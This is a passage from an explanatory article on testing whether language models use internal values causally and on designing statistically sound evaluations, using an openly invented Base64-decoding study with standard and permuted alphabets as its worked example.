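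Shen and Smith studied decoding in a much smaller network, with 85 million parameters. They trained separate copies on quotations encoded with 10 to 10,000 different substitution tables, keeping the total number of examples the same, and tested them on new tables. The copy trained on 1,000 tables failed to generalise, while the copy trained on 1,500, a tiny fraction of those possible, was nearly perfect. All the copies learned their training tables well, and those that failed on new tables learned fastest, probably by memorising. High accuracy on the training tables would therefore not have shown which copies could decode new ones.

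To see how the network solved new ciphers, Shen and Smith read out its predictions at each layer. The early layers relied more on letter frequencies, and the later ones formed words, much as people solve these puzzles. Relying on likely words is legitimate here because the network receives no key and has to find the substitution table that yields sensible English. It would be a shortcut in a test that states the table. Shen and Smith built this network only for cryptograms, so it is weak evidence of what a general language model does.

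### Testing whether a model uses a value

Being able to read a value inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. As *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) explains, a probe may have learned to solve the task on its own, and even when the information is there, the rest of the model may be unable to read it. To find out whether the model uses the value, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes.

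Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, did this with a task close to Base64. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to give one digit of a number *N* in base *B*. Counting digit positions *D* from zero on the right, the answer is

⌊*N* / *B*^*D*⌋ mod *B*,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod *B*" means taking the remainder after division by *B*. Base64 does the same thing with larger numbers. The 24 bits of "Cat" make the number 4,415,860, and its digits in base 64 are 16, 54, 5 and 52, which stand for Q, 2, F and 0. To get the 54, which is at position 2, divide by 64² = 4,096, round down to 1,078 and take the remainder after dividing by 64. Darade and Thorat used numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30.

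The networks got 99.83% of answers right on combinations of number and base that they had not seen in training. Probes could also read the intermediate values of the formula. At the position of the last input digit, *D*, they recovered *B*^*D* almost perfectly and explained 96% of the variation in *N* / *B*^*D*. But some of these values were nearly as readable before training, when the networks couldn't do the task at all, so being able to read them doesn't by itself show that the networks worked through the formula step by step.

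While a network was solving one problem, the researchers then replaced what its answer positions received from the position of *D* with the corresponding activity from another problem. If that route carried *N* / *B*^*D*, a change in any of the three inputs should have altered the answer. Activity from a problem with a different *N* or *B* never changed the answer, but activity from one with a different *D* switched it to the other problem's answer in 99.84% of cases. The route therefore carried only the digit position, although probes could decode much more from the activity at the position of *D*.

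A wider search showed that the three inputs reached the answer mostly by separate routes and were combined late, in a calculation that Darade and Thorat did not fully work out. The networks succeeded on new combinations, so this isn't evidence of recall. They probably computed the answer by some method other than the obvious formula, and the probes alone would have been misleading.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar but less clear-cut case in networks that match brackets. Researchers could remove the readable information about nesting depth and distance from the network's main stream without much harm. Accuracy collapsed only when they cut the link to the bracket the network had to close next. Further tests suggested that the network used the depth and distance information to find that bracket, so a value that looks irrelevant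 in one intervention can still matter.

None of this work settles how a leading model decodes Base64 or a shift cipher. *Base64Bench* calls the question a good project. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) demonstrates a method for studying it on a different task, predicting sequences generated by a hidden, changing state. The researchers wrote down several candidate algorithms, worked out what each would have to keep track of, and looked for those quantities in the model. They then altered the model's activity using information from a second sequence, to see whether its prediction moved in the direction each algorithm implied.

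For a shift cipher, researchers could look for the model's internal record of the shift. The string "fgnl" decodes to "stay" in rot-13 and to "tubz" in rot-12. If an open model decoded both shifts reliably, researchers could run it on the rot-13 prompt and replace its record of the shift with the one from a rot-12 prompt. If the answer changed to "tubz", and the same replacement worked for many other strings, the model would be using the shift as a number in a general calculation. If the replacement only produced some other wrong answer, a stored table for rot-13 would be more plausible, though the researchers might also have altered the wrong part of the model.

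## A complete probe worked through with numbers

An evaluator who can't look inside a model can still separate several explanations for its scores by varying two things in one experiment. The study in this section and all its scores are invented. The study tests whether a model decodes Base64 by a general procedure, without tools or written reasoning. Most of the formulas come from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for language-model evaluations.

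### The four conditions

The model decodes strings written in either the standard Base64 alphabet or a permuted one, which has the same 64 characters in random order. The correct answer is either likely text (new English sentences) or random letters in word-length groups. This factorial design combines each alphabet with each kind of text, giving four cells, each with its own 300 strings.

Every text has 34 characters. A program adds two filler digits to each, putting both at the end in 100 strings, both at the start in another 100, and one at each end in another 100. Every string decodes to 36 characters, or exactly 12 blocks, and the text starts equally often at each of the three positions in a block. In the permuted cells, the program draws a new alphabet for every string. Every prompt prints the alphabet with its characters numbered, and the evaluator cuts off each answer a few tokens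 past the length of the correct one.

Before running the test, the evaluator writes down what each explanation predicts:

| Explanation | Effect of a new alphabet | Advantage of likely text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General procedure | None, if the versions are equally hard | None |
| Skill with the standard alphabet only | Accuracy falls to near zero | None |
| Stored decodings of common blocks | Large fall | Clear with the standard alphabet, small or absent with new ones |
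| Repair of errors from context | A fall if the model makes more errors | Present with both, and usually larger where there are more errors to repair |

The last two explanations differ on whether likely text helps more with the standard alphabet or with new ones. If the effect of likely text depends on the alphabet, there is an interaction between the two factors.

### Scores and margins of error

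| Alphabet | Text | Correct, out of 300 | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Likely | 288 | 96% | 1.13 points | 93.1% to 97.7% |
| Standard | Random | 252 | 84% | 2.12 points | 79.4% to 87.7% |
| Permuted | Likely | 213 | 71% | 2.62 points | 65.6% to 75.8% |
| Permuted | Random | 198 | 66% | 2.73 points | 60.5% to 71.1% |

The standard error of an accuracy *p* from *n* strings is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but this works badly near 0% and 100%. A model that got 300 out of 300 strings right would have a standard error of zero, which would imply that it could never make a mistake.

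In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulated data to test 95% intervals from the usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). With 100 items, the intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The table uses the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend. For a perfect score on 300 strings, it would run from 98.7% to 100%. At 300 strings per cell, the choice of interval makes little difference, so the simple formula is good enough for the comparisons below.

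With the standard alphabet, likely text raises accuracy by 12 points. The standard error of a difference between two separate sets of strings is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors:

√(1.13² + 2.12²) = 2.40.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.7 points, so the interval runs from 7.3 to 16.7. The model therefore does better on likely text, which a procedure that treated all text alike would not do. With permuted alphabets, the advantage is 5 points, plus or minus 7.4, so it could be zero.

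### The interaction depends on the scale

In percentage points, the interaction is

(96 − 84) − (71 − 66) = 7.

The interaction's standard error, which combines all four cells, is 4.48 points, giving a margin of error of 8.8 points. The interval runs from −1.8 to 15.8, so we can't distinguish the interaction from zero with these data.

On the log-odds scale, the same scores give a different answer. Replacing each accuracy with ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) gives

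(3.178 − 1.658) − (0.895 − 0.663) = 1.29.

To get the standard error, the evaluator adds 1/count for the eight counts of right and wrong answers and takes the square root, which is 0.38. The interaction is now 3.4 standard errors from zero, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 2.03.

The scales disagree because one of the scores is near the ceiling. With the standard alphabet, random letters quadruple the errors, from 12 to 48. With permuted alphabets, they raise errors by only about a sixth, from 87 to 102. The log-odds scale reflects these proportional changes, so going from 84% to 96% is a much bigger step on it than going from 66% to 78%, although both are 12 points.

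Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the problem with a 100 km drive. Driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes when the starting speed is 40 km/h, but only 14 when it is 60 km/h. They explain that a change of scale can remove any interaction unless an effect reverses direction. In the invented study, likely text helps with both kinds of alphabet, and the standard alphabet helps with both kinds of text, so some scale would make the interaction disappear.

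Neither scale is wrong, but an evaluator who wants to draw a conclusion about how the model works needs a reason to choose one. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that researchers must specify how the measured probability relates to the process they want to study. One way to do this is to work out what each account of the text effect predicts for likely text in permuted alphabets, starting from the 66% for random letters:

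| What stays the same when the alphabet changes | Predicted accuracy | Can the data rule it out? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The gain in points | 78% | No |
| The proportional gain in correct answers | 75% | No |
| The ratio of the odds | 90% | Yes |
| The share of errors that context repairs | 91% | Yes |

The measured accuracy was 71%. If random letters added a separate risk of failure, for example because they are harder to write out, the proportional gain would stay the same. With the standard alphabet, random letters reduce accuracy from 96% to 84%, a loss of one eighth. The same proportional loss from 75% would give about 66%.

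The last row tests the repair explanation. If errors are independent, a cell with accuracy *p* has an average of −ln *p* errors per string. In the standard alphabet, this average is 0.174 for random letters and 0.041 for sentences, so context would have to repair 77% of the errors to account for the difference. If it repaired the same share with permuted alphabets, accuracy would rise from 66% to 91%.

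The analysis in points also counts against a model that repairs the same share of errors everywhere. A rise to 91% would make the text effect 25 points with permuted alphabets and the interaction about −13, well outside the measured interval. But this analysis can't show whether the advantage of likely text really shrinks when the alphabet changes.

For a practical question, points may be the right choice whatever the mechanism. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, discuss a study of lung cancer in which smoking multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2, and both together by 43.1. The combined figure is far below 221, the product of the separate figures, but not clearly above the 30.9 expected if the extra risks added up. The researchers wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking, so the number of extra cases mattered,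 and on that scale there was no clear interaction. Someone who needs to know how many more messages a model will get wrong has a similar reason to use points.

### How many strings to use

Margins shrink with the square root of the number of strings, so to halve the interaction's margin from 8.8 to 4.4 points, the evaluator needs four times as many strings, or 1,200 per cell. An interaction of 7 points would then be distinguishable from zero.

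It is better to work this out before the test. Adapting Miller's sample-size formula to four separate cells gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the cells) / (effect)²,

for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold. With the accuracies above, an interaction of 7 points needs about 965 strings per cell. The 12-point text effect needs only about 94 in each of its two cells. With 300 per cell, the study had only about a one in three chance of detecting a true interaction of 7 points, so its failure to find one means little.

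The evaluator could instead have the model answer each string several times. In an example by Miller with evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third, while twice as many questions would halve it. Since new Base64 strings take almost no effort to make, adding more of them is usually the better use of the same number of model calls.

### When to use a paired test

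The calculations so far assume that each cell has different texts. A better design would encode the same texts in both alphabets, because some texts are harder than others whatever the alphabet, and comparing each text with itself removes that variation. For the random letters, the invented results might be:

| | Right with a permuted alphabet | Wrong with a permuted alphabet |
| --- | --- | --- |
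| Right with the standard alphabet | 182 | 70 |
| Wrong with the standard alphabet | 16 | 32 |

The accuracies are still 84% and 66%. McNemar's test uses only the 86 texts with different outcomes. If the alphabet made no difference, about half of them should fall on each side, and the test statistic is

(70 − 16) / √(70 + 16) = 5.8,

which is very strong evidence of a difference. Pairing also reduces the margin on the 18-point difference from 6.8 points to 5.7.

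When few outcomes differ, the version of the test matters. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example in which seven patients changed in one direction and one in the other. The traditional exact test gives a p-value of 0.070. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split and gives 0.039. The mid-p version's false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they tested.

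A paired test is right for comparing two models on the same strings, but not for comparing likely with random text, because no sentence has a natural partner among the random strings. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that on a 164-question programming test, two typical models must differ by at least 11 points for an unpaired comparison to detect the difference, and by 8 for a paired one. If the evaluator also averages many answers to each question, a paired comparison can detect a difference of 2 to 4 points.

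### Why one permuted alphabet is not enough

An evaluator who shuffled the alphabet once and used that order for all 600 permuted strings would learn only how well the model handles that one alphabet. Another alphabet might be easier, perhaps because more of its characters are near their usual places. The claim is about new alphabets in general, so the evaluator has to sample alphabets as well as texts.

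Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the cost of using too few sources with school-level mathematics problems generated from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score varied between samples with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When they came from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The usual approximation is that margins grow by a factor of

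√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of items per source and *ρ* measures how alike the results from one source are. Qiu estimated *ρ* at 0.74 for the templates and 0.037 for tasks from the same software repository. If it were 0.05 for alphabets, the margin on the 71% score would be:

| Alphabets | Strings per alphabet | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 300 | 20.5 points |
| 10 | 30 | 8.0 points |
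| 30 | 10 | 6.2 points |
| 300 | 1 | 5.1 points |

With a single alphabet, the evaluator couldn't discover the problem, because there would be no other alphabet to compare it with. The invented study therefore uses a new alphabet for every string. Thirty alphabets with ten strings each would be a reasonable alternative for someone who also wants to know how much accuracy varies between alphabets. Berrington de González and Cox warn that estimates of such variation are fragile when there are few groups, so with five or ten alphabets it is safer to list the accuracy for each.

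If several strings share an alphabet or a text, the analysis has to take that into account. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which on one reading test were three times as large as the simple ones. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* demonstrates mixed models, which estimate the variation between questions along with the average score. For this study, a mixed model could be

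log-odds of a correct answer = *b*₀ + *b*₁*R* + *b*₂*P* + *b*₃*RP* + *u* + *v*,

where *R* is 1 for random letters, *P* is 1 for a permuted alphabet, and *u* and *v* are random differences between texts and between alphabets. The interaction is *b*₃. Anyone who fits this model has chosen the log-odds scale, perhaps without noticing, and should also convert the results back to percentages.

Results also vary with the wording of the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines tests in which a language model grades the answers. Intervals that ignored the choice of grader and prompt became less trustworthy as the number of items grew, because they narrowed around a result that depended on those choices. Exact-match scoring needs no grader, but the evaluator should still try several wordings of the prompt.

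### Why to write the predictions down first

Both calculations in the invented study are correct, so an evaluator could report the log-odds to show an interaction or the points to show none. The only protection is to choose the scale before seeing the scores and to explain the choice. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* makes a similar point about psychology, where theories often predict an interaction without specifying the scale, so researchers can correctly answer the wrong question.

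*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) compares ways of detecting interactions in audits of 13 language models. Most of the methods found the same three main interactions in the individual answers, but almost all their other results differed. The additional interactions were weaker and less likely to be significant again in a fresh sample. An evaluator who finds an unexpected interaction should therefore treat it as a prediction to test on the next set of strings.

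The plan should also name the main comparison, the rules for excluding blocked or unfinished answers, and the smallest difference that would matter. The evaluator needs that smallest difference to claim that two conditions are the same. If it were 5 points, the whole interval would have to lie between −5 and 5 to show that the interaction was negligible, and an interval from −1.8 to 15.8 does not. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses limits of this kind, along with a null test that compares two samples from the same model. Here, the evaluator could run the standard, likely-text cell twice with different sentences and check that the scores agree.

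### What the invented result supports

The lowest score is the most informative. The model decoded 66% of random strings in alphabets it had almost certainly never seen. It can't have guessed or remembered those answers, so it must have a procedure that uses the printed alphabet. If errors are independent, a score of 66% corresponds to an accuracy of 96.6% per block.

The original claim is still too strong, because the model's accuracy depends on both the text and the alphabet. If the model has stored decodings of common blocks, that would explain why likely text helps with the standard alphabet, and it fits the results better than repair from context does. The advantage of likely text should then shrink with a new alphabet, but the study can't show that it does. A direct test would compare words made of common blocks with words made of rare ones, all in the standard alphabet.

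For random letters, switching to a new alphabet lowers the score by 18 points. The study doesn't show how much of this drop comes from unfamiliarity and how much from extra difficulty, or whether the model translates each string into standard Base64 first.

### A paragraph for the report

Miller suggests printing the number of questions and the standard error next to every score, and giving differences between conditions their own intervals. A conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) also asks researchers to state which sources of variation their error bars cover. In this study, they cover the choice of strings and alphabets and the randomness of the model's answers, but not the wording of the prompt. A report on the invented study could read:

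With tools and reasoning off, Model X decoded 96% of new English sentences in standard Base64 (95% interval 93 to 98) and 84% of random letters (79 to 88). With a new random alphabet in every prompt, it decoded 71% of sentences (66 to 76) and 66% of random letters (60 to 71). Each score comes from 300 strings of 36 characters, with one attempt per string and one prompt wording, and only fully correct answers counted. Sentences scored 12 points higher than random letters with the standard alphabet (7 to 17) and 5 points higher with new alphabets (−2 to 12). The planned test of interaction was the difference between these two effects, which was 7 points (−2 to 16), or 1.29 on the log-odds scale (0.55 to 2.03). Only the first interval includes zero, so the conclusion about interaction depends on the scale. Model X has a decoding procedure that often works with unfamiliar alphabets and random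 text, but its score on ordinary Base64 overstates how well that procedure works. The test does not show whether new alphabets are harder or only less familiar, or whether the model first translates them into the standard one.

The evaluator should publish this paragraph with the model's version, the test date, the prompts, the generator and its seed, and the number of blocked or unfinished answers in each cell.
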